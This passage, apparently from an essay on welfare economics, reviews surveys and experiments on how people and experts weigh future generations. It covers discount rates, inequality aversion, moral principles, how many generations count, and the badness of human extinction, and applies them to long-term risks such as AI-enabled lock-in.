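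Even a successful vote is only weak evidence of the size of δ. A player who votes for 10 units instead of 20 gives up 10. If the next group then empties the pool, each of its members gains 20, so a player who gives a member of that group more than half the weight they give themselves should vote to preserve the pool. The threshold is also one half if every later group restrains itself and the chain never ends. A voter with a factor of 0.55 would therefore vote the same way as one who weights all groups equally, even though the first voter gives the tenth group after their own a weight of only 0.003.

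In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested whether groups choose differently when one member speaks for future generations. In the laboratory, groups of three discussed two options, chose one and divided the proceeds. One option paid the group more but reduced what later groups could earn, while the other paid less and left later groups' opportunities intact. Among ordinary groups, 28% chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for people in the future.

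The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain. The spokesperson may have made the others consider people they had overlooked, or may have signalled which answer the experimenters hoped for, since appointing a representative of the future shows an interest in it. Real representatives would also face lobbying, party discipline and disputes over what later people want, none of which arises when the only question is how much money to leave.

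The generations in these games were groups of people alive at the same time. They had similar prospects and lived in the same society, and the same experimenter paid them and guaranteed that whatever one group left would reach the next. The games therefore measure generosity towards strangers who play later. They cannot reveal a yearly discount rate on welfare, because almost no time passes, or show how people respond to growth, decline or doubts about whether anyone will be there to benefit. They do resemble lock-in in one way, because a single group's decision can remove the opportunities of every later group. But the loss in the laboratory is a few units of pay that nobody had yet received, and people may react differently when the loss is political freedom or a decent life.

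### Sharing with someone forty years away

Inoue, Himichi and colleagues (2021), in *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*, asked 824 Japanese adults to share hypothetical points, which earned nobody any money, with an imagined partner. Participants imagined themselves either in the present or 40 years ahead, with a partner in either the same period or the other one. They were aged 30 to 49, young enough to have a good chance of being alive in 40 years.

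They made 12 choices from sets of options like these: 350 points for themselves and 200 for the partner, 300 and 50, 300 and 300, or 300 and 400. The first option gives the chooser the most points, the second gives the chooser the largest lead over the partner, the third gives equal shares, and the fourth gives the largest total. For the 206 people in each row, the table shows how many chose the same kind of option at least eight times.

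| Chooser's date | Partner's date | Favoured self | Equal shares | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 24 | 149 | 26 |
| Present | Future | 22 | 88 | 87 |
| Future | Present | 42 | 76 | 74 |
| Future | Future | 24 | 110 | 64 |

People in the present were no more selfish towards a partner in the future than towards a contemporary. But with a future partner, they chose equal shares less often (43%, compared with 72%) and the option with the largest total more often (42%, compared with 13%).

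Inoue and colleagues conclude that people prefer to give more to whoever lives later. The third row partly supports this, because choosers who imagined themselves in the future favoured themselves about twice as often. But 74 people in that row gave the larger amount to the partner in the present, compared with 26 when both lived in the present. A more cautious reading is that people are much less likely to choose an equal split when the two live at different times, whichever of them lives first.

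This qualifies the evidence for equal shares in the British and American surveys. Choosing 300 each over 300 and 400 denies the partner 100 points and gains the chooser nothing, which is the levelling down that Parfit objected to. This choice requires a λ above 1 in the two-generation formula from the previous section. Discounted utilitarianism can't explain it at any δ or η, and neither can prioritarianism. Nearly three quarters of participants made this choice when the partner was a contemporary, but fewer than half did when the partner was someone 40 years ahead. On this evidence, an analyst who measured people's dislike of inequality between contemporaries and applied it to generations would overstate how much people insist on equality across time.

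People who chose the generous option also sacrificed nothing, since they received 300 points either way. Their choice shows that they are happy to see a later person do better than themselves, but not whether they would accept 250 points so that the later person could have 450. No real partner lost anything when people levelled down, so they might not insist on equal shares if they had to withhold actual money from someone in the 2060s.

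## Measuring time preference and inequality aversion separately

Someone who values 10 units of a benefit today as much as 20 units in 20 years has a discount rate of about 3.5% a year. That rate could reflect a δ of 3.5% and no concern about inequality, or a δ of zero and an η of 1.7 if the person expects later people to become 2% richer every year. Most of the surveys and experiments in the previous section cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not specify how well off later people will be. To separate δ from η, researchers have to specify how well off later people will be and repeat the question with them better off, worse off and in the same position.

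### One question and its arithmetic

Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, measured time preference and inequality aversion separately in 363 students at the University of Mons in Belgium, in 90-minute sessions. In one task, students imagine working for an environmental agency when a sand company wants to close part of a forest to the public. The company will pay the same for a site in either of two regions, which are alike except that forest covers 15% of one and 10% of the other. Students first choose between closing an area the size of ten football pitches in the greener region and closing one square metre in the less green one. The area in the less green region then grows in steps to ten pitches. The step at which a student switches to closing the site in the greener region shows how much worse they think it is to lose forest where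 there is less of it.

Suppose a student thinks closing three pitches in the less green region is as bad as closing ten in the greener one. Each pitch in the less green region then counts 3.3 times as much (10 ÷ 3). The greener region has 1.5 times as much forest, so 1.5^η = 3.3 and η is about 3.

In other tasks, one closure happens today and the other in 20 years. If forest cover stays the same, the effect of the later date on the answers gives δ. In two further versions, the later region has either 1.5 times as much forest as today's region (growth of about 2% a year) or a third less (a decline of about 2% a year). The Ramsey rule then gives η, with g as the growth rate of the environment. The second column of this table contains answers that would produce the students' average results. Those averages also cover tasks about air pollution and soil fertility, and tasks about gains as well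 as losses.

| Where the other closure happens | Area as bad to lose as 10 pitches | Yearly discount rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years, same forest cover | 12 pitches | 0.9% | δ = 0.9% |
| In 20 years, half as much forest again | 21 pitches | 3.7% | η = (3.7 − 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1.4 |
| In 20 years, a third less forest | 5.4 pitches | −3.1% | η = (0.9 + 3.1) ÷ 2 = 2.0 |
| Today, a third less forest | 3 pitches | none | η = about 3 |

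Under discounted utilitarianism, the three values of η should be the same. A student with an η of 3 throughout would treat losing 10 pitches today as equal to losing about 40 in the greener future, but the average answer was 21. For the depleted future, the same student would answer 3.6 pitches, but the average was 5.4. The students favoured whoever had less forest in every version, but most strongly when both groups were alive at the same time.

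This matters a great deal over long periods. If the same numbers applied to consumption growing at 1.5% a year, an η of 3 would give a discount rate of 5.4%, and an η of 1.4 would give 3%. A unit of consumption a century away would have a weight of about 0.005 at 5.4% and 0.05 at 3%. An analyst who measured η by asking about inequality today would give a richer future about a tenth of the weight that the students' answers about time imply.

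People on the political left may find a single η especially uncomfortable, because supporting heavy redistribution today requires a high η, which in a growing economy means doing less for later generations. In the Mons sample, Green and left-wing voters combined strong aversion to present inequality with low discount rates for a greener future, while voters for the centre and liberal-right parties had similar values of η in all three settings. The party groups had only 13 to 43 students each, and none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

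### Attitudes to risk, place and time

Discounted utilitarianism also uses η to describe attitudes to risk. Some other models separate risk from time, but Hepburn, Sælen and colleagues pointed out in *Risk, inequality and time in the welfare economics of climate change* that no model then available separated both from inequality between places. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) attribute the link between risk and time to the assumption that welfare at different dates adds up. Under that assumption, a person must dislike ups and downs in their consumption over the years exactly as much as they dislike gambling with it.

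If one η really covers everything, economists can measure it wherever the data are best. Groom and Maddison (2019), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, set out this reasoning and estimate η from people's behaviour in several areas. One method of this kind uses the income tax. It assumes that the government wants the tax to cost everyone the same amount of welfare, which implies that

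(1 − average tax rate)^η = 1 − marginal tax rate.

An average tax rate of 20% and a rate of 30% on the last pound of income therefore imply an η of about 1.6. But the politicians who set those rates were also thinking about elections and incentives to work, and their decisions were not about people two centuries from now.

*Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of over 3,000 people's attitudes to risk, income inequality between places and income inequality over time. The three attitudes were only weakly correlated, so an analyst who knows how much someone dislikes risk or present inequality still knows little about the weight that person would give to richer or poorer descendants.

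Venmans and Groom compared averages, whereas Atkinson and colleagues compared individuals. If everyone's η over time were half their η between contemporaries, the averages would differ but the two values would be perfectly correlated, so an analyst could measure the second and halve it to get the first. A weak correlation rules out this conversion. A weak correlation alone might not matter to a government that needs only an average, but the Mons results suggest that the averages differ too.

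### Noise, framing and the case for one η

Defenders of a single η can reply that people answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and that random error in the answers makes the underlying attitudes look less closely related than they are. A perfect correlation between two attitudes would appear as 0.5 if half the variation in each measure were error, and as 0.2 if four fifths were. The weak correlations in the survey of 3,000 people could therefore come from a single attitude that the questions measured badly.

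Random error explains the Mons averages less well, because errors in both directions should largely cancel out over thousands of answers. When Venmans and Groom kept only the students who never gave an inconsistent answer, η was 3.2 between contemporaries, 2.2 for a worsening future and 1.4 for an improving one. These students showed a larger gap than the whole sample. A second group of 183 students in 2020 gave 2.9, 1.9 and 1.2. The pattern also largely held when the researchers used only the first four questions and compared different students. This makes it less likely that students varied their answers because they had guessed the purpose of the study.

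*Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) used hypothetical choices to estimate how quickly extra consumption loses value in several settings, including gambles, spending over time, and gifts to richer or poorer families. Although the statistical model included error, the median values still ranged from 0.6 to 13.2.

Framing is harder to dismiss because it can push everyone's answers in the same direction. In the Mons experiment, the average δ was 1.25% for gains and 0.42% for losses, although δ is supposed to be the same for both. Rules of thumb can also produce different values of η where no ethical difference exists. A student might treat 10 pitches as equal to 5 in the less green region, and 10 pitches today as equal to 20 later, whatever happens to the forest. This student's estimated η would be 1.7 between contemporaries and zero over time.

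The average student responded strongly to forest cover, so this rule can't explain the results by itself. A weaker version, in which students adjust too little when a task combines a delay with a change in the forest, might explain why η looks lower over time than between contemporaries. But this would lower η by the same proportion whether the forest grew or shrank, so it doesn't explain why η was 2.0 in one case and 1.4 in the other.

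The way questions are asked also affects results in other surveys. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, asked representative samples in England about inequality in income and in health. In some questions, respondents traded the average level directly against equality. In others, they chose which of two imagined societies their grandchild should live in, without knowing the grandchild's position. Average inequality aversion ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5 across topics and methods, and the grandchild questions gave the higher values.

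Someone might choose an equal society for a grandchild only because the grandchild could end up at the bottom. *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005) separates risk aversion from inequality aversion by comparing choices between societies with choices between lotteries. The median respondent's risk aversion was between 2 and 3, but most people would also pay something to live in a more equal society. Comparing η values from different studies therefore gives only weak evidence against the standard model. The Mons results are better evidence because the same method produced all three values.

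These results have other limits. The participants were students, and the questions were about the environment, so the size of the gap may not carry over to income. Venmans and Groom also discarded about 27% of the switching points as inconsistent. Some students had switched back and forth, but the discarded answers also include those of anyone who would rather close ten pitches in the greener region than one square metre in the other, as a person who follows maximin would. The averages therefore describe people who accept trade-offs, and exclude both the most extreme concern for the worse off and any preference for burdening the region that has less.

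A defender can also accept that people use several values of η and still recommend that governments use one, because treating the same inequality differently in different settings looks arbitrary. The disagreement is then about whether the settings differ morally, and there are reasons to think they do. Later people can have more than earlier ones without anyone having been treated unfairly, whereas large gaps between contemporaries often result from institutions that could have distributed things differently. A generation that leaves a worse environment behind may also wrong its successors, while one that leaves a better environment does not wrong itself. Someone who holds these views would give answers in the same order as the Mons students without making a mistake.

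### Inequality in welfare itself

The Mons tasks can't show whether the students thought that forest does more good where it is scarce or were giving priority to the worse off. Venmans and Groom acknowledge that their η combines the two.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, isolated the prioritarian part by asking about welfare directly. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how other people in the country had answered. They then rated how important it is to raise someone by one point from different starting levels, with a move from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median respondent gave 80 for a move from 4 to 5, 60 for a move from 7 to 8, and 49 for a move from 9 to 10.

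Layard and Oparina summarise these answers with a number α, which plays the same role for welfare as η does for consumption. An extra point of welfare for someone at level w has a value proportional to 1 ÷ w^α. Their median estimate of α is 0.48, which makes a point at level 9 worth (2 ÷ 9)^0.48 = 0.49 times as much as a point at level 2. An α of 0.5 is equivalent to adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare, as in the earlier prioritarian example. Ordinary utilitarianism has an α of zero, and maximin is the limit as α goes to infinity.

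The estimate is statistically precise, but it depends on how the data are analysed. It falls to 0.39 if the fixed answer of 100 is included and rises to 0.62 if averages replace medians. It varies more with how well respondents understood the questions. Among the 21% who said the questions made no sense to them at all, α was −0.10, so their answers showed no concern for the worse off. It was 0.61 among the 27% who found the questions completely clear. Confusion therefore probably lowered the overall figure, though people who understand survey questions easily may also hold different values.

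Other methods give much higher estimates of inequality aversion. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a 2026 study in which Crispin Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the gambling study implies that moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. Layard and Oparina's survey implies more than 50, and an α of 2 implies 10. The gambles may partly measure caution, since people choosing for themselves under risk have reason to avoid a very bad life even if they do not care about inequality.

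Layard and Oparina's respondents compared people alive today. They saw the current distribution of life satisfaction in their own country, and the question mentioned no date. Using α = 0.48 to compare generations assumes that people judge a gap between generations as they would judge the same gap between people alive today. The Mons students did not do this for the environment. If α fell in the same proportion as η did in Mons, it would be about 0.32 for a worsening future and 0.23 for an improving one. A generation at level 2 would then get 1.6 or 1.4 times the weight of a generation at level 9, instead of about twice.

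The analyst also has to assume that a 7 will mean the same thing in 200 years as it does now. People may adapt to oppressive institutions and report that they are satisfied, or raise their standards as life improves. The estimate also uses no answers about people below level 2, because Layard and Oparina thought respondents would find such lives hard to imagine. Lasting misery caused by lock-in could fall in that range, where the formula's weights rise fastest. Purely by extrapolation, the formula gives an extra point at level 0.5 almost twice the weight it has at level 2.

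Finally, the survey does not provide a value for δ. Layard and Oparina's formula treats people symmetrically, which implies a δ of zero when applied to generations, but respondents had no chance to accept or reject that value.

### What experts recommend

Experts on discounting know the formula and can state δ and η directly. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on the subject. It asked them what discount rate on consumption an international organisation should use for safe benefits over more than 100 years, and asked separately for δ, η, growth and the risk-free interest rate. Martin Weitzman had earlier asked over 2,000 economists for a single rate, but not for their reasons. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

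The median recommended rate was 2% and the mean 2.3%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 10%. Over three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. They disagreed more about δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

Most experts did not get their recommended rate by putting their own numbers into the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues did the calculation for each expert, the result often differed widely from the rate that expert recommended. Some experts wanted to include the growing scarcity of things without a market price, such as a stable climate. Others wanted the organisation to apply broader principles of fairness and sustainability, or to involve the public in the decision.

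Many experts also mentioned uncertainty. If consumption may turn out much lower than expected, a guaranteed benefit is worth more, because it may reach people who badly need it. With δ at zero, η at 2 and steady growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 4%. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster that permanently destroys 30% of consumption, a formula that Drupp and colleagues reproduce gives a rate of about 2.9%. Experts who lower their rate for this reason are still discounted utilitarians, but they no longer assume a single path of growth.

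Economists have no special training in ethics, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, sent the questions economists had answered to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting. Twenty-nine replied, and 15 gave at least one number. The philosophers' median discount rate was 2.4%, compared with 2% among 197 economists, and both groups had a mean of 2.27%. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range included 2% in it. The similarity is suggestive at best, because only 11 philosophers answered these questions. Those willing to give a number may also be those most comfortable with the economists' framework.

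The philosophers' median δ was 0.075%, compared with 0.5% for the economists. Their median η was 1.25, compared with 1 for the economists, but that difference was not statistically significant. In a growing economy, the two differences nearly cancel out in the discount rate. The following table shows what happens when the economy shrinks. The last row shows a hypothetical expert who discounts later welfare but gives no weight to inequality.

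| View | Rate, 1.5% growth | Rate, 1% decline | Weight of consumption after a century of decline | Weight of welfare after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' medians (δ 0.5%, η 1) | 2.0% | −0.5% | 1.7 | 0.61 |
| Philosophers' medians (δ 0.075%, η 1.25) | 1.95% | −1.2% | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| Invented expert (δ 2%, η 0) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All three would recommend a single discount rate of about 2%, because they would all assume growth. But if an AI-enabled regime impoverished the world for a century, an extra unit of consumption at the end of that century would get about twice as much weight under the philosophers' median values as under the economists', and more than 20 times as much as under the invented expert's.

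Nesje and colleagues found the same cancellation in a climate model. The harm from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' median values and $227 with the economists'. Both sets of values kept warming to around 1.4°C at the end of the century. The model's economy grows, so it never reaches the conditions in which the two sets of values would lead to very different recommendations.

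The experts' comments also show disagreements that a median does not. One philosopher wrote that time has no moral significance in itself, while another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer. One economist expected 2% growth to continue for a century, while a philosopher thought climate change might bring anything from 2% growth to a 2% decline. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25, the philosopher's range of growth rates would give discount rates from 3% to −2%.

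Another philosopher would set η at zero for wrongful harm to later people, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On this view, the present generation can't excuse the damage it does on the grounds that its victims will be rich. But an η of zero also removes the extra weight given to poor victims, which seems wrong if the harm is a lock-in that leaves them in misery. Changing η can't account for both judgements, because they depend on who caused the loss as well as how well off the victims are.

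## Surveys of moral principles, of how far concern reaches, and of human extinction

Members of the public also seem to treat harming later people as a special case. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa to rate twelve statements about what people alive today owe future generations. The scale ran from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Respondents also imagined that their government wanted to ban a technology that would benefit people now but harm people in the future, and ticked every statement they would find a persuasive reason for the ban.

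| People alive today should… | Mean rating | Persuasive for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| keep nature and society clean for later people | 5.21 | 29.5% |
| avoid harming later people | 5.10 | 35.9% |
| make sure their actions do not end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | 32.9% |
| love later people and promote their welfare | 5.06 | 25.2% |
| develop the civilisation they inherited and pass it on | 5.04 | 30.4% |
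| treat later people as members of their own community | 5.02 | 26.2% |
| act so that later people will judge them well | 4.91 | 25.6% |
| ensure that later people have at least satisfactory welfare | 4.90 | 24.7% |
| look after the world on behalf of a higher authority | 4.87 | 27.8% |
| maximise the total welfare of present and later people | 4.84 | 23.6% |
| not let later people be disadvantaged without good reason | 4.75 | 29.9% |
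| make later people's welfare equal to their own | 4.71 | 21.7% |

Respondents rated avoiding harm and preventing the end of humanity above maximising total welfare and above giving later people satisfactory or equal welfare. The differences are small, with all twelve means within half a point of one another and close to 5, which stood for "appropriate". Ratings varied more between countries than between principles, with an average across all the statements of 4.35 in Japan and 5.28 in the United Arab Emirates. Indian respondents rated maximising total welfare (5.17) slightly above preventing the end of humanity (5.13).

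### Agreement without trade-offs

Respondents didn't have to choose between the statements, so the ratings can't serve as weights in a social welfare function. Moving from (8, 8, 8) to (7, 20, 30) raises total welfare but makes the generations unequal, and a respondent who gave both principles a 5 might accept the move or refuse it. The ratings can't be used to estimate δ either, because someone can agree that people should maximise the total whether they discount later welfare at 3% a year or not at all.

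The low rating for equality is especially hard to interpret because the statement required later people to be exactly as well off as people are now. People who hope their grandchildren will live better have a reason to reject it, even if they would strongly object to leaving them worse off. Respondents might have rated the statement "later people should be no worse off than we are" much higher.

Hiromitsu and colleagues sort the principles into two groups. "Survival justice" includes avoiding harm, preventing extinction and keeping the world clean, and "distributive justice" includes equality, sufficiency and total welfare. The evidence for this division is weak. They first tried factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose answers tend to vary together. It produced no stable groups in the full sample, where respondents tended to approve of everything. It produced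 two groups in some combinations of country and age, but among younger Americans the statement about survival was in the distributive group.

They then compared the countries' average ratings and found that Japan leaned towards the survival principles, and India and the United Arab Emirates towards total welfare and authority. But with only seven countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to meet the usual statistical standard, and only one of the twelve principles, the one about a clean world, does so on the dimension that separates the two groups. A difference between countries also doesn't show that individuals think in these two categories. Even if they do, a lead of 0.22 points for survival over total welfare falls far short of the absolute priority that a survival-first rule would need.

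People may also approve of a principle without intending to follow it. Hiromitsu (2024), in *The Role of Moral Principles in Resolving Intergenerational Conflicts of Interest*, asked 415 people in Japan how appropriate they found eight of the principles and how willing they were to act on each. Avoiding harm ranked first and equality last on both ratings. For avoiding harm, 62% of respondents chose at least "somewhat appropriate" and 56% were at least a little willing to act. Willingness was lower than approval for every principle except equality, where the two hardly differed. The principles therefore differed less in willingness than in approval.

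Hiromitsu suggests that the principles rank in order of how much emotion they arouse. A rule against harming people brings victims to mind, whereas equal or maximum welfare is abstract. If he is right, avoiding harm ranks first partly because its wording is vivid, and an equally vivid statement about inequality might rank as high.

### Reasons for banning a technology

The technology scenario comes closest to AI policy, but it mentions AI only as an example, alongside nuclear technology, and some respondents may have pictured reactors. The description gives no probability or duration and leaves open whether the technology would impoverish, oppress or kill later people. It does specify that the effect on them would be negative, which makes avoiding harm an obvious reason to tick. Respondents also imagined that their own country was the only one, which removes a common objection to banning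 AI development, that a rival would go ahead anyway.

Avoiding harm led total welfare by 12 percentage points for the technology ban, 11 for a tax rise to fight climate change and 5 for a tax rise to reduce public debt. The lead also varied between countries. In the technology scenario, 36% of Japanese respondents found avoiding harm persuasive and 12% found total welfare persuasive, compared with 28% and 20% of American respondents.

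Respondents judged only the reasons for a ban, so these percentages don't measure support for the ban itself. About 11% found no reason persuasive. Hiromitsu and colleagues think these people mostly object to the policy rather than the ethics, because many of them rated the principles favourably. In the climate scenario, 18% of those who found no reason persuasive mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of other respondents. That supports the explanation, although most of this group did not mention tax.

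The number of reasons offered seems to matter as well. The 2024 survey offered eight reasons for the climate tax, and 34% of the Japanese respondents found none of them persuasive. That share was 16% in the later survey, which offered twelve. The samples also differed, so the four extra reasons may not account for the whole drop.

### How many generations count

The twelve statements refer to later people without saying how much later. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that asked 3,876 Americans directly about distance in time. The title refers to the principle that every decision should take account of the seventh generation ahead, which is often attributed to the founding law of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Indigenous North American nations.

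In the first study, about 600 people wrote down how many future generations, each lasting 25 years, "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions. A second group of similar size answered the same question about governments. Law and colleagues also used a questionnaire to identify people they call impartial, meaning those who expressed strong concern for people living 1,000 years from now and no less concern for people living 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Between 16% and 23% of respondents qualified, depending on the study.

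The majority, who did not qualify as impartial, thought that collective decisions should take account of 9.0 generations on average, and government decisions 8.4. The impartial minority gave averages of 18.9 and 14.1. The wording of the question may have led respondents to give larger numbers, because it began with the statement that protecting the world for future generations is a universal value that most people share.

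Answers also varied widely around the averages. The majority's mean answer was 9.0 generations, with a standard deviation of 17.3, almost twice the mean. Since nobody can answer less than zero, a few very large answers must be raising the average. For example, if 90 people answered three generations and ten answered 63, the mean would be nine and the standard deviation 18, close to the real figures, even though nobody had answered nine.

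In another study by Law and colleagues, respondents divided 100 points of moral concern among the present generation and the next 100, which were grouped in fives. More than half the points went to the present generation, and concern was close to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. The method guarantees some of this result, because even someone who divided the points equally among the 21 groups would have given each fewer than five. When respondents instead rated their sense of obligation, without having to divide a fixed total, it lasted longer but also faded. On average, they felt less than half as much obligation to future generations as to the present one.

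The final study also let people give as much concern as they liked to each generation. They placed the present generation and each of the next fifty in one of four positions, scored 3 for the inner circle of moral concern, 2 for the outer circle, 1 for its fringes and 0 for outside it. Among the majority, the average score first dropped below 1 at the eighth generation, where it was 0.92. Law and colleagues treat this as a transition to almost no concern and connect it with the seventh-generation principle. That reading is generous, because a score that declines smoothly has to cross 1 somewhere, and 0.92 is hardly different from 1. The standard deviation was 0.89, so many respondents must have placed the eighth generation in the inner or outer circle.

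The scores can't easily be turned into a discount rate, because putting one group in the inner circle and another at the fringes ranks the groups without implying that three people in the second are worth one in the first. If a score of 0.92 out of 3 did mean that the eighth generation's welfare had 0.31 times the weight of the present one's, δ would be about 0.6% a year. The Maryland respondents, who traded lives now for lives later, gave answers that implied rates several times higher.

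Even the impartial minority gave the fiftieth generation an average score of just 1.22. Their questionnaire started at 1,000 years, so someone whose concern falls for the first thousand years and then stays level could qualify as impartial and still give that generation a low score. The questionnaire did not measure how concern changes within the first thousand years, which is what matters for a lock-in that lasts three centuries.

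### A cut-off, a curve or different types of people

At least three models fit these averages. In the first, everyone gives full weight to a certain number of generations and none to later ones. In the second, the weight everyone gives falls gradually with each generation, as it does with a constant δ. In the third, people differ, and some give weight to only the first few generations while others give weight to all of them.

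Averaging people's weights can easily make a cut-off look like a discount rate. If each person gives full weight to every generation up to a cut-off and none to later ones, and the cut-offs are spread evenly between one generation and twenty, the average weight falls steadily from each generation to the next. A discount rate fitted to those averages would not describe how any individual weights future generations.

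The models differ most clearly in how people respond to larger stakes. Suppose one programme brings 10 units of welfare to the sixth generation from now and another brings 100 units to the ninth. A person whose concern stops at the seventh generation prefers the first programme, and would do so even if the second brought a million units. A person with a δ of 1% a year values the programmes at 2.2 and 10.7 units, and chooses the second. In a mixed population, some people would switch as the later benefit grew and others never would. Researchers could tell the models apart by repeating the question while increasing the later benefit, but Law and colleagues did not ask people to choose between benefits.

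The choice of model can reverse a ranking of AI risks. In the fund's example, the programme against the attack is worth 10 units, and the value of the programme against lock-in depends on how many years of the lock-in a person counts. The lock-in would begin in 50 years, so each of the 90 people who stop after three generations counts only 25 years of it, which makes the programme worth 5 units. Each of the ten who look 63 generations ahead counts all 300 years, which makes the programme worth 60 units.

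If the fund holds a vote, the programme against the attack wins by 90 to 10. If it averages everyone's valuations, the programme against lock-in wins by 10.5 units to 10, and if it uses the average horizon of nine generations, that programme wins by 35 units to 10. The fund therefore needs to know how people's views are distributed and needs a principle for combining them.

These calculations treat "how many generations we should have in mind" as a limit beyond which welfare has no weight, but respondents may have meant something weaker. A voter could think that officials can't usefully plan more than 200 years ahead and still object to a policy that would certainly ruin the world in 300 years. Law and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether people meant their numbers literally, symbolically or as an aspiration.

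People's answers also change quite easily. In the last study, some participants first imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail where a child would later walk. They then read that harm is harm whenever it occurs, along with other arguments for protecting future people, and wrote briefly about how they could help. Law and colleagues estimated that participants extended their concern about 250 years ahead without the exercise and about 1,000 years with it. The arguments may have persuaded participants, or they may have noticed which answer the researchers favoured. Their concern for the present generation also rose, which fits either explanation.

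### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Someone who gives no weight to people beyond the next few generations would judge human extinction to be not much worse than a disaster that kills almost everybody, because most of the loss from extinction comes later. Parfit expected most people to share this judgment. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

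Respondents who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues count people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad. They randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the question.

| Version | Britain | United States |
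|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction held for the plain version. Anyone who thinks only about deaths should choose the first difference, which involves four times as many deaths. More people chose the second difference when the victims were zebras or when people were made sterile but nobody died, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

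The last row is the most informative about the form of people's preferences. A description of the lost future should not sway someone who counts only deaths, or someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing. Yet in Britain, the description raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 53 percentage points. The lives that extinction would prevent therefore seem to matter to roughly half the respondents, at least after someone describes them.

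The description changes the certainty of recovery as well as the quality of future lives. In the plain version, respondents could doubt that the survivors of an 80% catastrophe would ever recover. The reminder said that recovery was possible, and the last version said that it would happen. The rise from 50% to 77% therefore combines the effects of a better future and a guaranteed recovery.

It is also hard to infer a discount rate from these answers, because a discounted sum of welfare can support either of them. Suppose the 80% catastrophe leaves the population at a fifth of its size for 50 years, the population then fully recovers, and everyone always has the same welfare. At a δ of 3% a year, the first difference is 62% of the value of the future and the second is 38%. At 0.5%, they are 18% and 82%. The two are equal at a δ of about 2%. If life after the recovery is twice as good, they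 are almost equal even at 3%, so a person can move towards judging the second difference larger because of how the future is described, without changing their δ.

In the plain version, 17% of the British sample and 34% of a separate sample of Oxford students did not rank "no catastrophe" first and extinction last. These respondents never reached the second question, and Schubert and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Some of them may have thought extinction better than a ruined world with a few survivors. Maximin implies this ranking if the survivors' lives are bad enough, so the procedure may have excluded people whose views matter for comparing extinction with lasting misery.

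Respondents read about a future without war, crime or sadness, but no version described a bad future, such as one in which survivors' descendants live under permanent tyranny. The results therefore cannot show whether people would rather risk extinction or being locked into misery. An earlier study in the same paper offers a hint, because among its 183 American respondents, those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse (correlation 0.51). When asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the same people averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. They seem to care how good the future would be without being sure that each additional happy life makes it better.

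People may also value humanity's survival separately from anybody's welfare, as Scheffler argues. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people prefer a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. If both contain the same number of equally good years of life, an undiscounted sum ranks them equally and any positive δ favours the larger, shorter-lived one. The preference would then count against both methods of ranking, and in favour of giving survival some weight of its own.

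### Extinction as a public priority

People can think extinction would be terrible without thinking that preventing it should come first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) compared how likely people think extinction is with how likely it would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Among 185 Americans, the median estimate for the next hundred years was 5% and the median required probability was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

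The Americans' other answers depended heavily on whether they had to weigh extinction against other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a separate sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Similar gaps could easily appear between the principles in the seven-country survey if respondents had to rank them against each other in a real decision.

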